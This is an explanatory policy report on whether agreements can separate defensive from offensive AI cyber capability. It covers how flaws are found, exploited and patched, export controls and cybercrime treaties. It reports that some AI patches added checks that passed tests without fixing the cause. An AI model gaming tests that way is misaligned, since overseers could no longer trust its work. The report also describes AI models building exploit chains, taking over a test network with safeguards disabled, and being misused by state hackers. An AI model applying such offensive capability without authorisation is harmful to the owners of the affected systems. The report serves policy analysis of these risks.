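# Separating defensive from offensive uses in agreements on AI cyber capability

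## How software flaws are found, exploited and fixed, and what an agreement could restrict

AI systems can now search software for security flaws, write code that exploits them, and write fixes. Companies that maintain software, criminals and intelligence services all want this help. An agreement on AI cyber capability, whether between states or between states and companies, would aim to restrict the use of AI for break-ins but not for repairs. Whether anyone could write such an agreement depends on how the work is done, because attackers and defenders take much the same steps to find a flaw and prove that it matters.

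A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system's owner did not allow. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause some effect. A proof of concept is a minimal exploit built to show that a vulnerability is real and how serious it is. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before an intruder does.

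A zero-day is a vulnerability that its vendor does not know about, so no patch exists. Once a patch exists, practitioners call the flaw an N-day, and it stays dangerous on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch. Benincasa (2026) explains in *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice* that a zero-day's value rests on secrecy and drops as soon as somebody else finds the same flaw. Zero-days do not run out, because modern programs contain millions of lines of code, much of it old or borrowed, and the market tends to reward speed and new features over security. Public catalogues list hundreds of thousands of vulnerabilities, though researchers have seen attackers use only a small fraction of them.

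### One flaw, from discovery to proof

A hypothetical program opens documents that each contain a title, preceded by a number giving the title's length. The program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for the title, reads the number, and copies that many characters into the space. The programmer forgot to make it check that the number is no larger than the space. Ordinary documents cause no trouble, but if the number is too large, the program copies past the end of the space and overwrites whatever the computer keeps next to it.

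Someone first has to locate the faulty line. People can read the code, run static analysis (software that scans code for suspicious patterns without executing it), or use fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed files and records which ones crash it. CSET's *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, an overview from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that most flaws discovered in a given year are variants of known patterns. A missing length check is among the oldest of these patterns. Language models are well suited to finding such variants. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* describes how the AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Researchers put the target software in an isolated container, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. The model read the source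 code, formed hypotheses about where it might fail, ran the software to test them, and wrote a bug report with a proof of concept.

Such a search produces a list of candidate flaws. Some may not be vulnerabilities. For example, another part of the document reader may reject oversized numbers before they reach the faulty line. To confirm the flaw, the investigator makes a document with too large a number, opens it, and watches where the program fails. The investigator also checks whether someone has already reported or fixed the problem. In late 2026, there is a backlog of candidates waiting for these checks. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidates from six months of scanning, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

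The share of candidate flaws that survive review varies considerably. Anthropic and six outside firms assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated as serious and judged 90.6 per cent of them real, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had analysed 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. Nineteen described no vulnerability, and he confirmed six as low severity. Curl is a single project that security researchers have examined for years, so it probably has fewer real flaws left to find, but a maintainer still has to read the false reports.

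The overflow is a nuisance if it only crashes the document reader, but an emergency if it lets the document's author run commands on the computer that opened it. Operating systems make the second outcome difficult by placing data at unpredictable memory addresses and confining risky programs to a sandbox, a compartment with little access to the rest of the machine. An investigator may therefore need several flaws, each opening the way to the next, which practitioners call an attack chain.

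A proof of concept shows that a flaw can be exploited, and by custom it does something visible and harmless. Kumari, in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, describes one that launched the Calculator app on a Mac after the user's Chrome browser loaded a certain web page. An unreleased Anthropic model built it. It was one of five attack chains in Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), which the company published in October after reporting the flaws to the vendors. CSET had expected models to struggle with exploits this complex, but the October chains have made that view out of date. CSET also pointed out that defenders need exploits too, because rerunning an exploit after a repair is a good way to check whether the repair works.

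### Where the paths part

Up to this point the defender and the attacker may have done identical work on the document reader. What they do next differs.

Under coordinated disclosure, a defender who finds a flaw privately tells those who can fix it and withholds the details for a set period, customarily about 90 days. That period is shrinking. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) allows 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with those it reports from January 2027. The company argues that models can now help write fixes and that a bug found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, will cut its period from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For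 Serious Bugs*.

Next, the program's maintainers write the patch. The document reader seems to need only one added line, which compares the number with the space and refuses the document if the number is too large. But the same unchecked number may feed other parts of the program, and a hurried repair may block only the particular document in the proof of concept. CSET calls this mistake patching the exploit, and AI systems make it too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave two models from mid-2026 six complicated real vulnerabilities to fix. The models often repaired some of the vulnerable code and missed the rest, or added checks that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Few of the patches fully succeeded. Stronger models have appeared since, and six cases chosen for their difficulty are weak evidence about how models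 handle simple flaws such as a missing length check.

A patch protects users only after they install it. Publishing the fix also helps attackers find the flaw, since they can compare the old version of the program with the new one. Kumari describes a case from 2026 in which the research firm Hacktron AI used an autonomous system to find a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products, and Google saw attackers exploiting it after the public disclosure.

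Fixing lags well behind finding, at least in open-source software, where many maintainers are volunteers. Poireault reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 5,276 distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities in Anthropic's public ledger of 2 November, of which the company had marked 217 as fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), from the end of that month, gives a higher count of 629 confirmed patches. On either count, most of the flaws were still open. Organisations that repair their own code can move faster. The Indian Express reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview.

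The attacker tells nobody about the flaw. He turns the proof of concept into a reliable exploit and delivers it, for instance in a document attached to a plausible email. When the recipient opens the document, the attacker's commands run. He then installs software that survives a restart, so he keeps his access even if the recipient deletes the document. From that first machine he collects passwords and uses them to move through the network until he reaches what he wants, which he copies, encrypts for ransom or destroys. The length check matters only at the start, and Benincasa stresses that an operation needs much else, including skilled people, tools, infrastructure and an organisation to run it. He also notes that an attacker can get in without a software vulnerability, by deceiving staff or finding a badly configured system.

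AI systems can now do much of this later work too. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks, and its builders had not deliberately planted a way in. Two OpenAI models started with a connection to the network but no passwords for its Windows systems, and in every completed run they gained administrative control of the research section. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

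The test lacked many of the obstacles a real intruder would face. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to make models refuse or report harmful requests. No human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

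Attackers already use such systems. According to SC Media, suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations in a 2025 campaign. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in November 2026 Google found an exposed server containing an attacker's own AI framework for researching vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them.

A penetration tester works for the defender but may follow an attacker's path nearly to its end. He sends a malicious document, gets in, moves from machine to machine, and then stops and writes a report. He differs from an intruder because he has the owner's permission and works within any limits he and the owner agreed beforehand.

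### What "agreement" can mean

The strongest form of agreement is a binding treaty, which sets legal limits on what states hold or do. No such treaty governs cyber capabilities as such, and Benincasa thinks a comprehensive one is improbable. States cannot count exploits the way they count warheads. Inspectors would need access to national networks, which is hard to tell from spying, and governments rely on the same vulnerabilities for routine intelligence work.

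An export-control regime places fewer demands on its members. They agree on a list of goods and technologies, and each member then requires companies, under its own law, to get a licence before exporting them. The main example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states. Its lists cover systems for generating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", the group's term for software that evades or defeats a device's protections to extract data or alter how programs run.

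Non-binding codes state what responsible governments or firms should do but carry no legal penalty. A United Nations expert group agreed on eleven voluntary norms in 2015, and all member states later endorsed them. One covers the responsible handling of vulnerabilities, but it sets no deadlines and does not address flaws that states keep for their own use. The Pall Mall Process, led by Britain and France, is narrower and somewhat more concrete. It covers commercial cyber intrusion capabilities, its term for hacking tools and services for sale. It has produced a code of practice for states, and one for industry is planned.

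Governments can also reach bilateral understandings. In 2015 the United States and China each said they would not conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to benefit their companies. Softer steps include the confidence-building measures and risk-reduction dialogues with rivals that the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) lists among its policy options.

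Finally, AI developers can make commitments, alone or with a government. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and most such measures remain voluntary. Some commitments come close to an agreement with a state. For example, CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes a programme whose least restricted tier is open only to organisations that Anthropic and the US government vet together.

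### Four things an agreement could limit

An agreement must specify what it limits, whatever its legal form. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to build the document that exploits the missing length check, and the system does so.

A rule based on purpose would allow someone to build an exploit to test a patch but not to break into a stranger's computer, even if the two requests and the two resulting documents were identical.

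A rule could limit who may use the tool. Under vetted access, a developer would give the stronger cyber functions of its models only to people whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic's programme also limits what users may do with these functions. One tier covers defensive work such as malware analysis, and another adds authorised penetration testing but accepts only organisations.

An agreement could instead govern what people do to which targets, without restricting the tool or the exploit. The engineer could build what she liked and run it on her own machines, or on a client's with permission. Sending the document to a hospital or a power company without permission would break the rule, whether or not an AI system had helped.

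Finally, an agreement could require anyone who finds a flaw, such as the missing length check, to report it to the program's maintainers within a fixed time. If this duty covered governments, intelligence agencies would have to report the zero-days they now keep for their own operations.

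## The case that defence and offence cannot be separated

Some people who work in computer security doubt that anyone can write an agreement of the kind just described. They argue that attackers and defenders use the same skills, so limiting the attacker's AI system also limits the defender's. Most were arguing against restrictions that companies or governments place on AI models, and few had a treaty in mind, but the same objections would apply to an agreement. There are five objections, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

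### Attack and defence begin with the same work

Anne Neuberger was the US deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technology, and now advises the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In the firm's podcast *Cyber Resilience in an AI World*, she says that "the first steps of either exploiting or defending a network look exactly the same." Attackers and defenders both start by looking for coding errors, missing patches and badly configured machines. Sam Jones, who appeared with her, built his company, Method Security, on this overlap. It makes autonomous systems for both attack and defence, and its intended buyers include corporate security chiefs and the commanders of offensive and defensive military units.

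Suppose an agreement barred AI systems from searching for flaws on behalf of attackers. When a model finds the missing length check in the document reader's code, nothing in the code indicates whether the person who asked will report the flaw or use it. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a system that judges requests only by their content will refuse some legitimate ones and grant some harmful ones, because the same request can be either. Making the filter stricter reduces the number of harmful requests it grants but increases the number of legitimate ones it refuses.

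Brian Williamson, a consultant whose clients have included governments, regulators and technology companies, quotes Neuberger's sentence in a commentary for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. He uses it to argue that cyber capability is inherently dual-use, meaning usable for both legitimate and harmful ends, and he opposes new restrictions on models. He leaves out what Neuberger said a moment later: "What you then do with it is the key." According to her full remark, attackers and defenders differ in what they do after the discovery, which a rule might still govern. Wybitul also accepts that the requests look alike, and proposes checking who sends them.

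Defence and offence both begin with a search for flaws, which is a good reason not to regulate that search by looking at it alone. This has much less bearing on rules about who may search or what they do with the results.

### A defender has to build the exploit too

An agreement might allow AI systems to look for flaws but forbid them to write exploits. Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and security chief of the company Aisle, explains in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* why this would hurt defenders. They have to decide which flaws to fix first, and she thinks nobody can do that properly without understanding how an attack would work and how bad it would be. The AI skill that helps develop an exploit also helps with repairing code, reviewing it and investigating a break-in. The backlog of unchecked findings strengthens her point, since a working proof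 of concept is one of the few quick ways to identify the most urgent flaws.

Baloo has both relevant experience and a commercial interest through Aisle. According to a company post that Schneier quotes with approval in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, Aisle's AI system found all twelve of the zero-days that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced in January 2026. The Next Web reports that Aisle markets a product called Snapshot to organisations that cannot get access to Anthropic's Mythos. Restrictions on Mythos therefore send customers to Aisle, but a general limit on AI systems that can write exploits would probably restrict Aisle's product too.

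Zhuo, Ding and other university researchers take the argument further in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), starting with the economics of attacking. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they spent their time on valuable targets or on software with millions of users. An AI agent makes each extra attempt very cheap, so a criminal can profit even if it fails against most targets. That makes it worth attacking small, neglected systems that nobody would have bothered with before. The researchers argue that current tools for detecting vulnerabilities find flaws but do little to predict how attackers will use them. They say defenders need agents that attack copies of the defenders' own systems, to learn which flaws an attacker could realistically exploit. The paper cites Zhuo's earlier work on producing training data for offensive agents, so these researchers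 also have a stake in the argument.

This is a strong case for letting defenders build some exploits, but a weaker one for letting them build every exploit an attacker might want. A maintainer who sees that a length check is missing can add it without working out how to take over the machine. A laboratory exploit also doesn't settle which flaws matter in practice. Benincasa argues that whether a flaw becomes useful in real operations depends less on its technical severity than on who controls the knowledge of it. A proof of concept can also stay crude, because it has to work only once, on a test machine, whereas an intruder wants something that works reliably on other people's computers without attracting attention. A rule could in principle allow the crude version and forbid the polished one, but the difference is one of engineering effort, and a model that can write the first can probably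 be pushed to write the second.

Baloo does not claim that restrictions achieve nothing. Asked for the best case on the other side, she said that a capable model makes years of expertise available to anyone, and that controls on access can slow its spread and raise attackers' costs even if they do not stop the most determined. She wants policymakers to ask whether the total benefit to defenders outweighs the help to attackers. The answer could differ from one restriction to the next, which makes her position much more modest than the claim that no line between defence and offence can exist.

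### A penetration tester rehearses the whole attack

After breaking in, penetration testers move between machines, avoid detection and try to reach valuable data, just as attackers do. Even an agreement that restricted only these later steps would therefore restrict defensive work. Jones wants the institutions that people depend on to be tested continuously, with the tester "seriously acting as an aggressor" rather than just running a light scan. Such tests used to cost too much to run all the time, but AI could change this. If an AI system had to stop at the first machine, a bank could not use it to find out whether an intruder would reach its payment records. The system would also have to try to avoid detection for the bank to learn whether its security staff would notice an intruder.

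The overlap between offence and defence varies a lot from task to task. The first column of the table draws on a classification of offensive skills by the AI security firm Pattern Labs, and the second gives a defensive counterpart for each. The third column, which is not part of that classification, estimates how much the two overlap.

| Attacker's skill | Defender's counterpart | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
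| Gathering intelligence about a target | Monitoring threats and keeping track of one's own systems | Large: both need a map of the machines and their weak points |
| Writing malware and attack tools | Writing and automating security tools | Much of the programming skill, less of the finished product |
| Using general and specialised tools to carry out an attack | Running and tuning security tools and controls | Large for penetration testers, smaller for staff who run the defences |
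| Staying hidden during and after an operation | Detecting and investigating intrusions | Opposite tasks, though each side studies the other's methods |
| Getting in through technical flaws or by deceiving people | Removing flaws and bad configurations, and writing safer software | Finding the flaw is common to both; delivering an exploit and repairing code are separate |

The row on hiding and detecting is the hardest to reconcile with the view that offence and defence involve the same work throughout. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) forecasts that AI will probably help defenders more, because it is good at detection and struggles with deception. He may be wrong about the models, but his forecast depends on detection and deception being different skills.

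Much ordinary defensive work also has no offensive counterpart. Joshua Saxe, who worked on language models and security at Meta until 2026, is among the firmest opponents of restriction. Yet his *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) lists tasks that an intruder would never do for defenders: closing administration pages that anyone on the internet can reach, requiring a second proof of identity at login, removing permissions that staff do not need, dividing up networks in which every machine can connect to every other, and repairing broken logs. An AI system has to find these weaknesses before it can fix them, so defence and offence still share that first step, but the fixes are of no use to an attacker. In another post, from March 2026, Saxe complains that the most effective AI security tools are the dual-use ones that discover vulnerabilities, while defensive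 tools lag behind. This complaint implies that he sees a difference between the two kinds of tool.

Some criminal work has no defensive use. Neuberger describes a ransomware trade in which one group gains and sells access to networks, a second builds exploits, a third negotiates with victims, and a fourth handles payment and decryption. The first two groups do the work that involves breaking in, and a penetration tester may need the same skills but has no reason to extort anyone. An agreement that forbade AI systems to help with ransom negotiations would be easy to justify, but it would not limit the ability to break into networks.

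Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders must teach AI to hack, but they also propose a boundary of their own. Developers would test each version of an offensive agent and decide from its measured ability where it may operate. The agents would work only inside audited cyber ranges, cut off from the public internet, with every action recorded in logs that nobody could secretly alter. Developers would use the results to make patches and tests, and to train separate agents that only detect attacks, trace their causes and repair code. They would release these defensive agents and keep the offensive ones confined.

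Zhuo and colleagues think offensive AI is indispensable, but their proposal to confine offensive agents to cyber ranges still draws a line between offence and defence. A cyber range holds copies of real systems, while Jones wants to test companies' live networks, where the forgotten servers and wrong settings are. An agreement that confined offensive agents to ranges would rule out much of that testing. Zhuo and colleagues also admit that keeping expert hacking agents in the hands of responsible researchers may be harder than training them, and they suggest access controls as a possible solution. Their scheme assumes that an agent can be good at repair without being much use for attack, which researchers can measure.

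### There is no single object to ban

Arms-control treaties usually limit a named thing, such as a missile or a chemical. A cyber capability is hard to name in that way. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) breaks it into five parts (PETIO): people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure.

He ranks people first. Besides hackers, a military cyber unit needs linguists, lawyers, analysts who know the target country, and planners who can say what the operation is for. Exploits can target known vulnerabilities as well as zero-days. In December 2016, Russian-backed hackers who cut the power in large parts of Ukraine used a known vulnerability in Siemens relays to get past a substation's automatic protection. Tools are hard to test before use because the attacker cannot be sure what is on the target's network. Some infrastructure runs a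 particular operation, such as the servers that send commands to captured machines, and some prepares for future ones, such as databases of targets and training ranges. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. The organisation has to coordinate all of this and approve it.

Egloff and Shires (2021), in *Offensive Cyber Capabilities and State Violence*, likewise describe offensive cyber capabilities as a combination of people, technologies and organisational attributes. Benincasa, applying PETIO to arms control, notes that exploit code is so easy to copy that counting it would mean little, and that a vulnerability is only one short-lived component among many. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Saxe (2026) makes a related point as a warning against panic. He rejects the idea that exponential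 growth in AI vulnerability discovery will bring exponential growth in attacks, and points out that similar reasoning about cheap, convincing chatbots would have predicted a flood of scams. If he is right, a ban on writing exploits might prevent fewer attacks than its supporters expect.

These points are a strong argument against a treaty that tries to ban "cyber weapons" as a class, but they don't rule out every limit. If an operation needs five things, taking away any one of them may hinder it, and Smeets argues that assembling all five is slow and expensive. The Atlantic Council (2021) argued that earlier efforts to stop offensive capabilities from spreading failed because they treated those capabilities as tools, and it urged governments to look at the whole chain by which people create and spread them. It drew on much the same facts as the PETIO argument but found more places to intervene.

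When Smeets wrote in 2022, finding flaws, writing exploits and steering an operation all took scarce specialists. An AI model can now do a good part of each. Some of what he lists under people, exploits and tools has therefore moved into a single file of model parameters, or weights, which an agreement could name. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) discuss a fully autonomous military system that plans and carries out cyber operations. They warn that someone who obtained its weights could rebuild it without the rest of the original system. While a company keeps its weights secret, the file has an identifiable owner. Once anyone publishes or steals them, an agreement again has no single object to control, because nobody can recall the copies.

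### A ban may make defenders complacent

Dubber and Lazar add an objection that would hold even if someone found a clear line between defence and offence. They suggest that a ban on military AI cyber agents might make defenders complacent and draw money away from defences against such agents. Presumably, executives and legislators who heard that states had outlawed these agents would stop paying for protection against them. Their organisations would then be easier to attack for criminals and rogue states that never intended to comply.

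A ban could lead to complacency about defence, but Dubber and Lazar give this argument one sentence and no evidence. Their own paper suggests that complacency arises without a treaty. They observe that operators of critical infrastructure have long neglected familiar precautions, such as dividing up networks and keeping non-digital backups, because of cost, complexity and misplaced confidence in their existing safeguards. A ban could make this neglect worse, but states could pair the ban with spending on cyber defence, which would address much of the concern.

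Dubber and Lazar do not oppose every restriction either. They want governments to keep such agents away from proxy groups, and researchers to consider the risks before publishing the weights of systems that can carry out a full penetration test, even though defenders would like to have such systems. Their better arguments against a ban concern enforcement. Offensive cyber tools are cheap, their use is easy to deny, and their code leaks. Hacking tools from the US National Security Agency spread quickly to criminals after a group called the Shadow Brokers published them.

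Saxe's opposition also rests on enforcement. Stopping the spread of AI cyber capability, he writes, would take more cooperation than the United States and China have managed on Taiwan, Iran or climate change. He wants American companies to offer their strongest cyber functions widely and to release more open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can run and alter. For models that companies keep under their own control, he also wants monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. He expects attackers to avoid these models for fear of being caught, although the suspected Chinese state hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 were not deterred. Saxe's preferred policy still depends on separating offensive from defensive use, because monitoring is worthwhile only if a company can tell an attacker from a penetration tester often enough.

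## The case for exempting defensive purposes

An agreement could restrict hacking tools but exempt anyone who uses them for defence. In 2013 the member governments of the Wassenaar Arrangement added hacking tools to their export-control lists, and they spent the next four years debating how to exempt people who secure computers. Criminal law has contained a similar exemption since 2001. Nobody wrote these texts with AI models in mind, but drafters of an AI agreement would probably start from their wording, and the Wassenaar controls have been in place long enough to provide some evidence of their effects.

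### What the 2013 controls covered

The campaign for export controls began with spyware. *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) recounts that, after the Arab Spring uprisings of the early 2010s, tools from Western companies such as Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team were found to have helped governments abuse human rights. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) reports that the British and French governments then negotiated two additions to Wassenaar's list of dual-use goods. One covered systems that monitor internet traffic on a national scale, and few people objected to it. The other covered items connected with intrusion software.

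Wassenaar defines that term by whether something evades or defeats a device's protections. The definition would probably cover a finished exploit for the document reader, because the exploit has to get past the operating system's defences before it can run the attacker's commands.

The members controlled equipment and software "specially designed" to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. They also controlled "technology" for developing it. In export law, "technology" means the information needed to make or use something. They were aiming at packages like the one Hacking Team sold to police forces and intelligence agencies. A dissident could therefore cross a border with spyware on her phone without a licence, while the company that sold the software to control it needed one.

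The definition excluded a few ordinary tools by name, such as debuggers, which programmers use to watch a program run. It had no exemption for defensive purposes. A researcher who explained how her exploit defeated a protection was arguably handing over technology for developing intrusion software, whether she explained it to a colleague abroad or to the foreign company that had to fix the flaw.

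### The American draft rule

The United States tried to write the new controls into its own law in May 2015. The Commerce Department's draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* in the Federal Register, would have required a licence to send the listed items anywhere except Canada and removed nearly all the exceptions that let exporters skip the application. The department said the controls covered network penetration testing products, as well as proprietary research into vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. It said it would favourably review exports to American companies' subsidiaries in most countries and to a few close allies, but would by default refuse licences for anything that had or supported zero-day exploit capabilities.

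American export law also treats the release of controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Two engineers sharing an office in California could therefore have needed a licence to discuss an exploit if one was an Indian citizen.

The department had asked the public whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research, and almost 300 comments came in. In *Information Security Controls* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, grouped them into three complaints: the entries were too broad and described the technology inaccurately, the licensing burden would fall on legitimate business, and the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple research. Hinck adds that the security companies Symantec and FireEye objected to the definition itself, because their protective products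 also hook into a system and modify its code.

The European Union put the same 2013 wording into law fairly quickly. As Korzak describes it, Europeans argued mostly about how far the controls should protect human rights. The wording therefore cannot fully explain the American opposition. Part of it came from the department's own additions, above all the loss of the usual exceptions and the presumption against zero-days. An agreement on AI would run the same risk, since each government would have to turn the common text into its own rules.

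### The renegotiation

The department dropped its draft, and in March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker said that the United States would try to remove the intrusion software controls altogether. Any change to the Wassenaar lists needs the consent of every member, and in December 2016 the others refused. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that the American delegation had wanted researchers to be free to share exploit code across borders, and organisations to be free to move penetration-testing code internally. The delegation secured only minor changes of wording.

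The delegation did better a year later. Its technical advisers included Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security and co-author of the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. In December 2017 the members agreed on three changes:

- They replaced the words about operating intrusion software and communicating with it by "command and control", so that the entries fitted tools for directing malicious code on someone else's machine more closely.
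- They excluded technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".
- They excluded software that only delivers updates, provided that the owner or administrator of the receiving system has authorised them.

A further note preserved governments' right to check whether people who rely on the exclusion for disclosure and incident response actually qualify for it.

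This was less than the Americans had asked for in 2016. The exclusion for disclosure applies to information, and the tools stayed on the list. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies the arms trade, points out that the new notes did not expressly exclude penetration-testing tools or exploits. It also sees signs that some governments use the controls to regulate the more advanced ones.

### How the American exemption works

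The United States adopted the revised controls in October 2021. They took effect in March 2022, and the department published a final version that May.

Under the American definition, vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to the people or organisations whose job is to fix it or to coordinate the fix, and analysing it with them, as long as the aim is to get it fixed. The definition of cyber incident response covers sharing the information that people with the same job need to deal with an incident. Both definitions therefore depend on who receives the information and why. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* lists recipients who may qualify: software developers, a company's own security staff, emergency response teams, and organisers of bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Another researcher who is only curious about the flaw does not qualify.

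Some commenters thought these definitions too narrow because researchers routinely share information unrelated to repairing a particular flaw. The department refused to widen them, replying that much of this information, such as descriptions of attackers' tactics, had never needed a licence (Federal Register, 2022). That reply does not help two researchers who want to share a new exploitation method privately. They can publish it, because the regulations do not cover published information, but then any attacker can read it too.

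The department created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE, for the tools themselves. An exporter who meets its conditions can send the listed items to most of the world without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover embargoed countries, or government bodies in a longer list of countries that includes China and Russia. Private customers in the most sensitive countries qualify only if they are subsidiaries of American companies, banks, insurers or medical institutions, or if the export serves vulnerability disclosure or incident response. A defensive purpose is generally not enough to qualify a government body in the listed countries. In one of the bureau's examples, an American specialist trains a partner company's incident responders in a country such as China. He may release controlled software to them without a licence, but he needs one if government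 officials join the class.

ACE also has an end-use test, which is the part most relevant to AI. The exporter loses the exception if, at the time of export, he "knows" or has "reason to know" that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems "without authorization by the owner, operator or administrator". The test depends on authorization, so officials do not have to decide whether a piece of code is offensive.

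Commenters asked what "reason to know" meant. The department answered that it means the same as "knowledge" elsewhere in the export regulations. That term includes awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer knowledge from wilful avoidance of the facts, so exporters cannot protect themselves by deliberately not asking.

Under the first version of the rule, an exporter could have avoided the end-use test by adding encryption to his product. Penetration-testing software that includes encryption usually stays on an older list of encryption products, and the exception for that list had no such test. The department fixed this in 2022 by copying the test into the encryption exception.

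### The criminal-law version

Export controls require permission before a transfer, while criminal law lets people act without permission and punishes them afterwards if their purpose was unlawful. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, opened for signature in 2001, takes the criminal law approach to hacking tools.

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires each party to criminalise producing, selling, importing or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access, where the person acts intentionally and "without right". Its second paragraph excludes liability where the person does not intend to commit such an offence, such as in "the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise. Covering only programs made exclusively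 for crime would have made the offence nearly impossible to prove, while covering every program that could be used for crime would have made guilt depend on intention alone. The drafters expected the compromise to exclude most dual-use tools.

Article 11 of the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime repeats this arrangement almost word for word, including the exception for authorised testing. During the negotiations, security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, objected that the exception protects too little. It applies only to the article on tools, and the separate article on illegal access has no equivalent for good-faith research, although states may choose to require dishonest intent. Legal protection for someone who notices a flaw in a public website and probes it without permission so that she can report it therefore depends on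 her country's choice. This matters for AI because an agent that searches widely for flaws will often test systems whose owners have not authorised it.

It is too early to learn much from the UN treaty, because few states have ratified it. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and 71 states and the European Union signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, according to the United Nations. The United States did not sign, and told The Record that it was still reviewing the text. UNODC, the UN office responsible for the treaty, says that it is open for signature until 31 December 2026 and needs 40 parties to enter into force. In April 2026, Viet Nam became only the third state to ratify it, according to Viet Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN convention against cybercrime*.

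### A model, an agent and an exploit

Suppose an American company offers a general AI model, and a second American company uses it to build a penetration-testing agent. A German bank buys the agent and runs it on the bank's own machines. The agent finds the missing length check in the document reader and writes an exploit for it.

The general model probably falls outside the intrusion-software controls, however good it is at writing exploits. Those controls apply to software "specially designed" or modified to generate, direct or deliver intrusion software, and nobody designed this model specially for that. But a developer who gives a version of the model extra training in exploit writing has arguably modified it to generate intrusion software. Neither the Wassenaar text nor the American guidance specifies how much training counts as modification. The Budapest test is clearer, since a model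 that also drafts contracts and translates novels is not "primarily" a tool for crime.

The agent is more likely to be controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security reads the controls as covering a penetration-testing tool if its makers specially designed it to launch exploits or other malware that meet the definition of intrusion software. In its view, they do not cover a scanner that only finds flaws, or a testing tool that makes no attempt to avoid detection. An agent is therefore more likely to need a licence the more closely it imitates a real intruder. ACE would let the seller deliver such an agent to the German bank without a licence, unless the seller had reason to know that the bank would use it against someone else. A sale to a Chinese ministry would need a licence whatever the ministry's purpose. Under Article 6, both sales would be lawful if the purpose was authorised testing.

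American officials state that exploit code is outside the entries, whether or not it uses a zero-day. SIPRI's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) reports that some other governments treat exploits as covered, and quotes one official as making an exception only for exploits connected with vulnerability disclosure. The same exploit could therefore leave one Wassenaar country freely but need a licence to leave another.

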